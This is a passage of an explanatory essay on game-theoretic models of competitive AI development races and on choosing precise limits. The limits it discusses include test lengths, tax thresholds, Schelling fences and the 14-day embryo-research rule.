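Suppose there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, even its own. In equilibrium, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Adding rivals lowers safety because a team suffers from its own safety cut only if it wins, which is less likely with more rivals, while the cut still improves its chance of winning by the same amount.

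If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e). If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, because with any more safety, the second team would rather cut corners and overtake it. Safety again can't exceed 1 in either case.

With e = 1 and μ = 2, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

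| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 33% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% |

In this model, knowledge of capabilities raises the risk of disaster because teams adjust their safety to their position. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting safety, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut safety too. But knowing rivals' capabilities as well isn't always more dangerous than knowing only one's own. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 0% when teams know no capabilities, 56% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows everyone's.

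*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* builds on this model and draws from it the main lesson that each team can rationally cut its safety to win, even though a disaster in which nobody wins then becomes likely.

### When regulation and cheaper compute help

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models developers who repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one but, with probability p, suffers a setback and loses everything.

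In a short race between two developers, where the final prize matters much more than income along the way, two unsafe developers reach the prize s times as fast as two safe ones but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both do better if both are safe when s(1 − p) is less than 1. But a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe will choose unsafe development whenever 3s(1 − p) is more than 1.

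If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these conditions give limits of 33% and 78%. When the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%, developers choose unsafe development, although they would all gain from a rule against it. Above 78%, they choose safety without a rule, and below 33%, a rule requiring safety leaves them worse off. In longer races, Han and colleagues found conditions in which developers were too cautious and would have gained from a push to take risks.

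The argument against regulation at low risk depends on counting only the developers' payoffs. If the setback also harmed the public, regulation could be worthwhile at risks well below 33%.

Governments can also affect a race by changing the price of compute (the chips and data centres that AI developers use). *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their spending between performance and safety. When the developers are alike, cheaper compute lowers the danger only if safety improves faster than performance as spending grows. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster very unlikely, much as a big lead lets a developer take more care in the Armstrong model. But a subsidy to a developer that is only slightly more careful than its rivals often makes disaster more likely.

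*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build AGI (artificial general intelligence). In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level.

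Above that level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain how a company can sincerely warn about AI while spending billions to build it.

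### How much delay a racing lab accepts

Most of these models describe the direction in which competition pushes labs, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to calculate how far it pushes them. He models three AI labs during a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its compute for safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the future value of all three.

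Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe occurs if it hasn't already. Adding up the monthly hazards gives a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe.

Delay lowers this hazard by giving safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but raises it by making labs run dangerous systems for longer. When labs spend half their compute on capability research, a month of delay removes about 0.108 of cumulative hazard through extra learning and adds about 0.026 through extra exposure, for a net reduction of about 0.083, or 8.3%. As labs slow down, each further month of delay reduces the hazard by less. A lab slows until one more month would reduce cumulative hazard by less than its "hurdle", the smallest reduction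 it considers worth a month's wait.

The hurdle is lowest when a common rule sets the same research share for every lab. No lab then loses ground to another, so the only loss from a month's delay is a longer wait for rewards. Gan discounts future rewards at a rate r of 0.25% a month, so the hurdle is r.

Suppose instead that N labs choose separately and a lottery decides who wins the commercial prize. A lab that delays by a month still bears the full loss from waiting, but it reduces only its own share of the hazard, 1/N of the total. It stops delaying when V/N = r, where V is the hazard avoided if every lab waits a month. Each lab therefore keeps delaying only while V exceeds Nr, which is 0.75% with three labs.

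In a race, delay also lowers a lab's chance of winning the prize. Gan uses κ for how strongly a head start improves the odds and π for the prize's share of everything the labs could gain. A lab loses r + κ(N − 1)π/N from a month's delay, and setting this equal to V/N gives a hurdle of Nr + κ(N − 1)π. If κ is 0.075, a lab with a year's head start has 2.5 times its rival's chance of winning. If π is also 0.5, the hurdle is 8.3%.

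| | Common rule | Separate labs, prize by lottery | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle per month | 0.25% | 0.75% | 8.3% |
| Compute spent on capability research | 0.06% | 0.33% | 50% |
| Length of takeoff | 69 months | 55 months | 18 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 6% | 12% | 75% |

Gan assumes that each lab's compute doubles every six months, whatever the lab does. After 69 months a lab has about 2,900 times its starting compute. Even a research share of 0.06% is then more compute than the lab had in total at the start, so research has not completely halted. The figures would change if a common rule also slowed the growth of compute.

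The common rule is also much stricter than one that delays takeoff by only a year. The best rule within that one-year limit has labs spend 7.7% of their compute on capability research. Under this rule, takeoff lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

The model's results also depend heavily on the number of labs. Two racing labs would finish in about 28 months and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four would spend as much as the model allows on capability research, finish in under 15 months and face an 81% chance of catastrophe.

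### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan assumed his main inputs rather than measuring them, and he calls the scenario illustrative. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and chose κ to match. The model therefore takes an 18-month race as given rather than predicting it, and calculates what the same labs would do under a common rule or with no contest for the prize.

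This also limits what we can learn from the size of the racing hurdle. Discounting and the shared hazard alone can't make labs race as fast as Gan assumes, so he attributes the rest of their speed to the prize. If labs race for some other reason, such as a belief that they are more careful than their rivals, he would still be counting that as part of the contest.

In his sensitivity checks, a common rule still greatly lowers the chance of catastrophe. It falls from 75% to 4% if takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The racing hurdle is then only 1.7% a month, because there is less hazard for a month of delay to remove.

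It is less certain how much of the added risk comes from the contest, because the answer depends on which cause Gan removes first. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. If he first makes each lab count all the hazard its own research adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

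The calibration fails when takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, or when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because no value of κ then makes labs choose the assumed research share. In the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median estimate is 5% to 10%. He replies that his figure should be higher because it is the risk given a full-speed takeoff. That's fair, but someone who thinks even a full-speed takeoff carries a 10% risk can't use his calibration. At that risk, discounting and the shared hazard alone would make labs race past the 50% share.

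Gan's conclusions also depend on whether time makes AI safer. He assumes that a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard from later systems by almost two-thirds. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, so a racing lab would not slow down and a common rule would not require it to. People who accept his account of competition could therefore still disagree completely about speed limits if they disagree about what safety researchers would achieve with the extra time.

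### One careful lab, open research and safety audits

Gan also considers one lab slowing down alone. If it adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound every lab. If the lab cuts its share only to 5% or 10%, it achieves 28% or 30%, respectively, of the reduction from a common rule at that level.

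These results are poor compared with a common rule, but an 18-point fall in the chance of catastrophe is still very large. Rivals may respond more or less strongly than this. Gan finds that when the race is nearly equal, rivals slow down if the prize is large enough compared with what each lab would keep anyway, and speed up if it is smaller. His three-lab example is exactly at the boundary between these two responses. The University of Chicago reports a more hopeful result from the Bueno de Mesquita model, in which rivals slow down when one firm convincingly commits to doing so. Predicting whether restraint will spread therefore requires knowing how rivals value the prize.

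Open publication does much better in Gan's model. If every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about capability, no lab can get ahead, so speed no longer helps anyone win the prize. Each lab's research also advances every other lab's AI, so a lab bears all the danger its research adds. The hurdle therefore falls to r, as it does under a common rule.

Gan notes that real publication would fall short of this because labs would publish late, keep some research private, and inform foreign rivals. He also treats catastrophe as AI systems pursuing goals their developers never intended, so his model leaves out the danger that someone might use published research to do harm. For people who worry mainly about misuse, the model gives little reason to favour open publication.

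Audits reduce risk less if labs can still choose their speed, as they can under the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. If audits made every lab devote 25% of its compute to safety rather than 5%, labs would feel safer going faster and would raise their capability research from 50% to 75% of compute. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if a common rule also limited speed.

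So labs offset only part of the benefit of better safety. These audits would reduce danger slightly more than if one lab almost stopped its research. Whether an audit would lead a lab to spend five times as much on safety is a separate question.

### When developers can respond to each other

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it throughout takeoff, so it can't punish a rival for breaking a voluntary pledge to slow down. This matters for his claim that labs wouldn't keep such a pledge.

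In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that can change their development speed at any time. The natural stopping point is a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research improves. There is no danger below the threshold, but if either firm's AI goes above it, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means keeping level with the threshold as it rises.

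Let g be the threshold's speed as a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. When both race instead of pacing, profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When one firm holds back and its rival doesn't, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these figures with the hazard from racing, which they summarize as a single rate:

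- If the hazard is below the first figure, the firms race, because racing pays even when both do it.
- If it is between the two, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium.
- If it is above the second figure, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens should race too. In the paper's example, the leading firm loses about 1.5% of its payoff by slowing down for a while against such a rival. Changing what the firms expect of each other could therefore be enough to end the race. Each could make a *conditional commitment*, promising to keep pacing as long as the other does and to race if the other stops.

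To keep that promise, each firm has to see what the other is doing. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it may have a lead its rival can't close by the time the rival finds out. In the middle range of hazard, pacing therefore survives only if the delay before a rival finds out is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh think that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help by shortening that delay.

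In the Armstrong model, knowing a rival's position often made the race more dangerous. Teams in that model choose their safety level only once, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to check on each other. Repeated choice is more realistic for AI companies because they release new models every few months, at least until one company gains a decisive lead.

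Even then, faster information doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm can't restart once it has stopped, and that danger comes only from further development. If firms see each other stop immediately, the race ends at or before the point where the proportional gain in a firm's profits from another step no longer exceeds the added chance of disaster. If they find out very slowly, they may never stop.

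The paper then supposes that each firm suspects its rival might be the kind that never stops. If the firms have little trust in each other, both race until disaster. If they have moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end. Slightly faster news can then make things worse, because a firm may prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. Much faster news solves the problem again.

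These papers also differ on whether a worse danger slows a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a high enough hazard makes firms pace themselves. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe does not deter developers, because the same loss appears in every developer's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. That makes sense if a developer expects the same catastrophe whether it or a rival deploys first. If its own restraint makes catastrophe less likely, the loss no longer cancels out. Warnings about how bad a catastrophe would be may therefore slow a developer less than evidence that its own choices affect the risk.

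### People and language models in the same race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people to compete in a race. In each round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

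Players also earned money in each round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which reproduced the game for language models, reports that two safe players earned 1 each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. But a winner who had used unsafe development could lose everything. The chance of this was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe.

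The average race lasts nine rounds. Here is what a player who made the same choice every time could expect from a race of that length:

| Player's choice | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59.0 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe, 10% maximum risk | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| Always unsafe, 60% maximum risk | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Always unsafe, 90% maximum risk | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching its rival's choice, whether safe or unsafe. Most of the danger in these versions comes from players expecting each other to be unsafe.

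Before running the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Most clearly, players copied their rivals. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 80% higher if the rival had just done so. Players who were behind also chose it more often than players who were ahead.

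The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe choices, each extra step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). The estimates also imply that the effect disappeared or slightly reversed when the player had just made an unsafe choice and the rival a safe one. The researchers looked for these patterns after their main predictions failed, so the patterns should be tested again in a new experiment.

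The experiment's rules may also explain part of the result. A player who finished behind kept their earnings and faced no risk from past unsafe choices. A losing player therefore had little reason to be careful, whether or not they were afraid of falling behind. An AI company that is losing a real race could still cause an accident and would share in any catastrophe. The experiment also left out harm to anyone else, which is the main reason people worry about these races.

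Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game and added races with three to five players. Players earn less per round in these larger races. In a three-player race, each player earns 0.33 per round if all develop safely. If one switches to unsafe development, it earns 1.71 and the other two earn 0.14 each.

The models didn't share a strategy. Some chose unsafe development at similar overall rates but responded quite differently to rivals and to being ahead or behind. Adding players had no consistent effect.

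Before interpreting the models' choices, the researchers tested whether the models understood the game. Models could often recite the rules but were weak at tracking the race and calculating expected payoffs. Some also chose differently when the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic or changed the labels for the two options, although the game was the same. The results apply only to the models and prompts tested, and they are poor evidence about how AI agents would behave in a real race. They also give reason not to use language models as cheap substitutes for people in this kind of research.

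### What would have to be measured

Like the two-firm example, all these models assume that a developer gets a larger share of the benefit of its own speed than of the danger that speed creates, so developers go too fast for their own good as a group. In most of the models, more rivals also make disaster more likely. Gan found this with up to five labs even when he held the danger from each lab's research fixed, although in that case adding labs could make each one slow down.

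Models and experiments disagree about whether one developer's restraint leads others to hold back, whether openness helps, and whether greater danger slows developers down. The answers depend on what the modeller assumes about payoffs and about whether developers can react to each other.

None of the models measures how dangerous AI development is, how much a head start is worth, or how much safer an extra month would make the next system. Gan's formula shows how much these numbers matter. If the prize made up half as much of the labs' potential gains, with everything else unchanged, the racing hurdle would fall from 8.3% to 4.5%, and labs would cut their research share from 50% to 8.4%. Without any rule, the chance of catastrophe would then be about 49% instead of 75%.

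The models also cover mostly the developers' own gains and losses. Someone choosing a speed for the public would add the harm to everyone else, which is a reason to go slower than Gan's common rule. They would also add the benefits to people of having better AI sooner, such as new medicines, which are a reason to go faster. They would need estimates of both to say which matters more.

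## Choosing an exact number within a defensible range

Rough estimates of gain and harm usually leave a range of acceptable settings, such as 8 to 12 weeks for the manager's test. She still has to pick one number so that the laboratory can book staff and the sales team can promise a release date. Otherwise, each may plan around a different guess.

The owner could pay for a study to narrow the range, but it may cost more than it is worth. When one owner controlled both firms, any cut between half a week and a week and a half earned each firm at least 375,000 dollars, and the best cut earned each 500,000. Knowing the best cut could therefore add at most 250,000 dollars across the two firms. If the study costs 300,000, the owner is better off picking a cut from that range without it.

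Picking a number also creates a reason to keep it, because other people plan around it. Nine weeks would have suited the manager just as well as 10, but once the laboratory has booked 10 weeks and customers expect a release after that, switching to nine would disrupt their plans.

### Five years or 59 months

Lawmakers often have to pick numbers like this. In the 1920s Kentucky charged 20 cents per 100 dollars to record a mortgage if the debt ran for at least five years, and nothing if it ran for less. The Louisville Gas and Electric Company owed about 37,600 dollars on 18.8 million dollars of 30-year bonds. It paid under protest and sued. In *Louisville Gas v. Coleman* (1928), the US Supreme Court sided with the company. The majority said Kentucky could charge more for longer loans, but could not tax one loan and exempt another when the only difference might be that one ran for 60 months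 and the other for 59.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, joined by three other justices. Holmes (1928) pointed out that the law has to separate night from day and childhood from maturity, so somebody has to fix the point where one ends and the other begins. That point looks arbitrary when considered without the need for it. He thought judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". Kentucky wanted to tax large money-market deals and spare people who mortgaged their homes for small loans, and Holmes could not say that five years was the wrong dividing line.

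On this view, a critic of the five-year line has to show that it falls outside the reasonable range, not just that 59 months would have done as well.

But the majority had noticed a real problem. A small difference in the length of a loan made a large difference to the tax. Justice Brandeis, who also wrote a dissent, listed many similar lines that the Court had already accepted. One law required fire inspections for hotels with 50 rooms but not for those with 49. Under an Illinois inheritance tax, someone who inherited 10,000 dollars kept 9,700, while someone who inherited 10,001 kept 9,600.96, which is 99.04 dollars less.

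Lawmakers can soften such a jump without giving up exact numbers. Oklahoma charged two cents per 100 dollars on mortgages of less than two years, and two cents more at each of two, three, four and five years. A firm could sell to a few customers after nine weeks of testing and to everyone after 10. With smaller steps, less depends on which side of a line a case falls, so it matters less that the line could have been elsewhere.

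### Exact rules and case-by-case standards

The manager could avoid choosing a number by telling the laboratory to test "for a reasonable time". Lawyers call this kind of instruction a standard, as opposed to a rule such as "test for 10 weeks". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act and a court decides what a standard required afterwards.

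A rule therefore costs more to write than a standard but less to use. Suppose a regulator would have to spend $500,000 to find a suitable length of testing for a type of product, and each release would then cost $5,000 to check. Under a standard, each release would cost $50,000 in legal advice and disputes. The rule would be cheaper overall if there were at least twelve releases. If firms released that type of product only once or twice, the regulator would waste money by working out an exact number.

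Rules can also fit badly. A 10-week rule is too strict for a product that needs three weeks of testing and too lax for one that needs 20. But Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided, so a standard can be crude and a rule can set different testing periods for different products. A regulator worried about poor fit can therefore write a more detailed rule, though it will take more work to write and follow.

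A standard has another disadvantage when firms compete. Each firm can persuade itself that its own shorter test is still reasonable, and neither can be sure whether the other has broken the standard. A *bright line*, a limit exact enough that anyone can tell whether it has been crossed, makes it harder for firms to drift toward shorter tests in this way.

### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

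Enemies in a war can sometimes keep to a limit even when they barely communicate and no court can enforce it. In a later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) tries to explain which limits they can keep. His main example is poison gas, which the European powers did not use against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War.

The two sides could have tried to agree on limited use of gas, perhaps only against soldiers or only by the side defending itself. Schelling accepts that some such limits might have made sense, and that many might have been more impartial than a total ban. But with "some gas", each side has to guess much more than with "no gas" about how much the other will accept, where, and in what circumstances. If one side then uses gas in a way it thinks is allowed, the other may see a violation and abandon all limits.

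Schelling makes the same argument about nuclear weapons in *Arms and Influence*, excerpted in the blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). If an army may use 10 nuclear weapons, it is hard to say why it may not use 11. Once it has used one on an especially important bridge, it will find a second target that is almost as important.

These cases illustrate Schelling's theory but don't prove it. Each side also feared retaliation, as he stresses, and commanders may have doubted that gas would help them. Simplicity helps the two sides settle on the same limit, and fear of retaliation gives them a reason to keep it.

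Schelling thinks something similar happens in ordinary bargaining. There is often a range of deals that both sides would accept rather than walk away. Each could hold out for a little more, and each knows that the other might give in. They settle when they reach a point from which neither expects the other to retreat. Someone who has demanded 60% and comes down to 50% can plausibly stop there, and her best defence may be to ask "If not here, where?" If she comes down to 49%, the other side will expect her to keep going.

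Zero, round numbers and existing practice are all focal points. Zero is one because the first step away from it is a change from none to some. Schelling illustrates round numbers with a car salesman who calculates his lowest price as $2,507.63, which invites the customer to ask for $2,500. Existing practice can become a stronger focal point over time. According to Schelling, the decision not to use nuclear weapons in Korea set a precedent that made people more reluctant to use them in later wars.

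### An obvious number can still be a bad one

An obvious number is not necessarily a good one. Schelling says that the outcomes people converge on are often not particularly fair. After the Second World War began, countries had to agree on how to share the costs of an international relief agency. They considered many complicated formulas but chose 1% of each country's national product, which was also what the United States had wanted. A skilled negotiator can gain an advantage by making her preferred number look like the obvious one before the talks begin.

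Agreeing on an obvious number can cost the two firms money. Each breaks even with the full 12-week test, their existing practice, but would make 0.5 million dollars with 11 weeks. If an agreement collapses and both cut six weeks, each loses 12 million. Suppose they would certainly keep to 12 weeks, because any cut would be a clear violation, but might not keep to 11. Then 11 weeks is the better agreement only if its chance of collapse is below 4%. Above that, they should give up the extra profit and agree on 12.

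Existing practice can also be far too lax, so the firms should first rule out the bad part of the scale, then look for a number that stands out in the rest.

### Gandhi and the pill

The blogger Scott Alexander calls a line of this kind a "Schelling fence" when people commit in advance to defending it. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, he imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to commit murder. This seems a good deal, since Gandhi would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. He then gets the same offer repeatedly.

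Suppose Gandhi is always comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous than he is now, but no more. He plans to take five pills and stop. But by the time he decides whether to take a sixth, he has already lost 5% of his reluctance to murder and is comfortable with losing another 5%. If he follows his current judgment at each step, he eventually becomes a murderer, which the original Gandhi would have done anything to avoid.

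Alice, who turned the dial for money, also did better with a plan, but she wanted the same things at every setting. Gandhi's pills change the values he uses to judge the next pill, so he has to set his limit before he takes the first. He could swear to take only five. If he doesn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend who would destroy them if he took a sixth. He then gets five million dollars and stays almost as peaceful.

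A firm can change in the same way without a pill. If it cuts testing, the engineers who care most about testing may leave, and the people who stay will decide the next cut. If the board sets a limit while those engineers are still there, the limit will reflect what the engineers know.

Alexander also applies the idea to playing a computer game late at night. At midnight he would always rather play another 10 minutes, and at 12:10 another 10. If he has committed to stopping at midnight, he can see the choice as between stopping now and probably playing all night. Midnight works better than 12:10 because it is a round number. At 12:01 he may need a different kind of limit, such as the end of the current turn.

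A fence can hold in the middle of a scale, though it may need time to become familiar. Alexander notes that some European countries have banned Holocaust denial for years without people there worrying that wider censorship would follow. He suggests that tradition has made the exception a new fence.

### What a fence leaves out

Someone who always keeps to a fixed limit may ignore useful information about the effect of moving it. Suppose the firm commits to 10 weeks of testing and then finds that the tenth week almost never reveals a fault. If it refuses to consider nine weeks, it delays every product by a week for little benefit.

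*Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking*, a blog post written in reply to Alexander's, illustrates this problem with a parent who stops work each day to collect the children. Drawing on the management scholar Clayton Christensen, the post argues that each evening at home also helps build a habit of family dinners, which will be harder to start when the children are teenagers. A parent who considers only the small loss from missing one evening on a busy day, when someone else could collect the children, leaves out this benefit. A fence is most useful when the main harm of a step past it is hard to measure or appears much later.

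According to the post, however, fences can keep people at an old setting after circumstances have changed. They are also a poor way to control a measured result, because people start to aim at the measure instead of what it stands for. If the firm requires each test to find at least 20 faults, for example, its engineers can reach 20 by reporting trivial ones.

One reader's comment on the post suggests that people can keep the fence and still use new information if they never break a rule but sometimes replace it, then follow the new one. Before changing it, they should know what the new rule will be and prefer its results. If nothing is found in the tenth week for product after product, the board can move to nine weeks for all later products, but it shouldn't skip the tenth week for one product because it is late.

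Another commenter worries that a fence may bind people to their old opinions after they have changed their minds for good reasons. That can happen, so it matters why they changed their minds. Gandhi wants a sixth pill because of the first five, not because he has learned anything about murder. A board that wants a shorter test after seeing two years of fault reports has a much better case for moving its fence.

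### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Embryo research has one of the best-known limits of this kind. After the first birth from in vitro fertilization (IVF) in 1978, the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for the new technology. The committee, which reported in 1984, accepted that an embryo develops continuously and that no single stage is the biologically correct place to stop. It still thought the law needed a precise limit, partly to reassure a public worried about what scientists might do.

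The committee recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory beyond 14 days after fertilization. It based this limit on the primitive streak, a band of cells that appears at around day 15 and marks the line along which the body will form. Until about then, an embryo can still split into twins, so the committee treated the streak as the start of an individual's development.

The primitive streak is a natural stopping point for someone who cares about when an individual begins. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists instead suggested 17 days, because the nervous system starts to form at around that time. People who believed that an embryo has a full right to life from fertilization rejected all these numbers. Knowing when each change happens did not allow biologists to say which one should matter most.

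Warnock later explained that having a limit mattered more than the exact number, and that she wanted it in days because anyone can count them. Scientists might disagree about whether an embryo has reached a certain stage, but a laboratory can record the date of fertilization. The law Parliament passed in 1990 used both the stage and the number. Researchers must stop when the primitive streak appears, which is presumed to happen by the end of day 14, not counting any time the embryo spends frozen.

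The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* notes that the limit has now applied in the UK for over 30 years. It was easy to keep until 2016, because nobody had grown a human embryo in a laboratory for much more than a week. Two research teams then reached 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the limit. From then on, the rule prevented research that scientists could probably have done.

In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited research. It called for public discussion in each country instead of proposing a new number. In Kaplow's terms, the society replaced a rule with a standard by saying that specialist committees could judge individual proposals where the public and the law supported such work.

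In 2024, Britain's fertility regulator proposed raising the limit on embryo research from 14 days to 28. Supporters say that studying embryos in their third and fourth weeks could help explain miscarriages and heart defects. They add that researchers can study later stages with tissue from terminated pregnancies, but have little material from these two weeks. Parliament would have to change the law, and the 14-day limit was still in force in December 2026. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has been reviewing the limit and asking members of the public to consider three possible approaches.

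The Netherlands has relaxed a different restriction. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 in November 2026 to let scientists create embryos for research. Previously they could use only embryos left over from IVF, which were already too old to show what happens just after fertilization. The new law keeps the 14-day limit, although in 2023 the country's Health Council recommended 28 days. It also forbids researchers to implant these embryos or make genetic changes that future generations could inherit. Opponents still fear that it will lead to "designer babies".

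People who predicted a slide can point out that scientists began to press for a longer limit soon after they became able to reach the old one. Scientists may do the same at 28 days. A limit does little to reassure the public if it moves whenever it starts to restrict research. The Dutch vote also shows that lawmakers can keep one number fixed while relaxing a rule on something else.

Britain's 14-day limit hasn't moved in more than 30 years, and the proposal to move it has gone to public review rather than through a series of small exceptions. A new technique also changes how much research a limit prevents, which is a good reason to review it. Whether a move to 28 days would be a reasoned revision depends on the reason Parliament gives. The argument that researchers can't study days 14 to 28 in any other way gives Parliament a reason to stop at around 28, but the argument that researchers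 could learn more would support 42 days just as well. So far the history looks more like a reasoned revision than a slide, but if Parliament relies on the second argument, opponents will be right to expect a request for another extension.

### What to look for in a number

A number outside the range that the evidence supports is a bad choice, even if it is simple or people have used it for a long time.

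Other people must also be able to see whether a firm has kept to the number it chose. A rival can see when the firm releases a product, but not when it began testing. Two firms that agree to test for 10 weeks might therefore announce the start of each test, or let an outside inspector check.

The number should be hard to meet without serving its purpose. A firm could run a 10-week test with half the staff, a Kentucky borrower could avoid the tax with a 59-month loan, and a developer could split up or relabel its training to stay below a legal limit on compute. The British embryo law addresses one such problem by defining exactly when the count starts and whether time spent frozen is included. It doesn't cover every case, because scientists can now build embryo-like structures from stem cells, and these have no date of fertilization. *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026)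 includes these embryo models among the research that France's next bioethics law could affect.

If rivals have to keep the same limit, it should be one they can recognise without a long explanation. This favours round numbers and existing practice, but only among settings that are already acceptable. A firm acting alone can give this less weight, though its staff will still find 10 weeks easier to remember and defend than nine weeks and four days.

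Finally, the number should leave a margin for error on the side where mistakes cost less. Suppose the owner of both firms thinks harm is equally likely to be half or twice what her original formula says, so the best cut is either two weeks or half a week. Cutting 0.8 weeks gives each firm an expected 400,000 dollars, compared with 273,000 for the midpoint of 1.25 weeks, because cutting too much when harm is high loses more than cutting too little when harm is low. She could round the 0.8 weeks down to five days, which is easier to remember and costs each firm less than 5,000 dollars in expected earnings.

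## Holding and revising a setting while rivals move

Suppose the two firms agree to run 11-week tests, a cut of one week each. If each were releasing only one product, neither would keep the agreement, because each does best to cut six weeks whatever the other does. But firms usually release one product after another, and a firm that breaks the agreement on this product may be worse off on the next as a result.

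### What a firm loses by breaking an agreement

Suppose both firms cut only one week per product until one of them breaks that limit, and both then cut six weeks from every later product. While the limit holds, each makes $0.5 million per release. A firm that cuts six weeks while its rival still cuts one makes $6.75 million on that release, $6.25 million more than if it had kept to the limit. On every later release it loses $12 million instead of making $0.5 million, so it is $12.5 million worse off each time.

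Whether this is a good bargain depends on how much the firm cares about later releases. Let w be the weight it gives the next release compared with this one. If w is 0.5, a dollar from the next release counts as 50 cents today, and a dollar from the one after that counts as 25 cents. The firm does best to keep the agreement if w is at least:

(6.75 − 0.5)/(6.75 + 12) = 1/3

The top line is what the firm gains by breaking the agreement. The bottom line is the difference between its payoff when it breaks the agreement and its payoff in the race that follows. The same calculation works for other limits:

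| Shared limit (weeks cut) | Payoff if both keep it (millions) | Payoff from breaking it once (millions) | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.75 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 4 | −4 | −3 | 0.11 |

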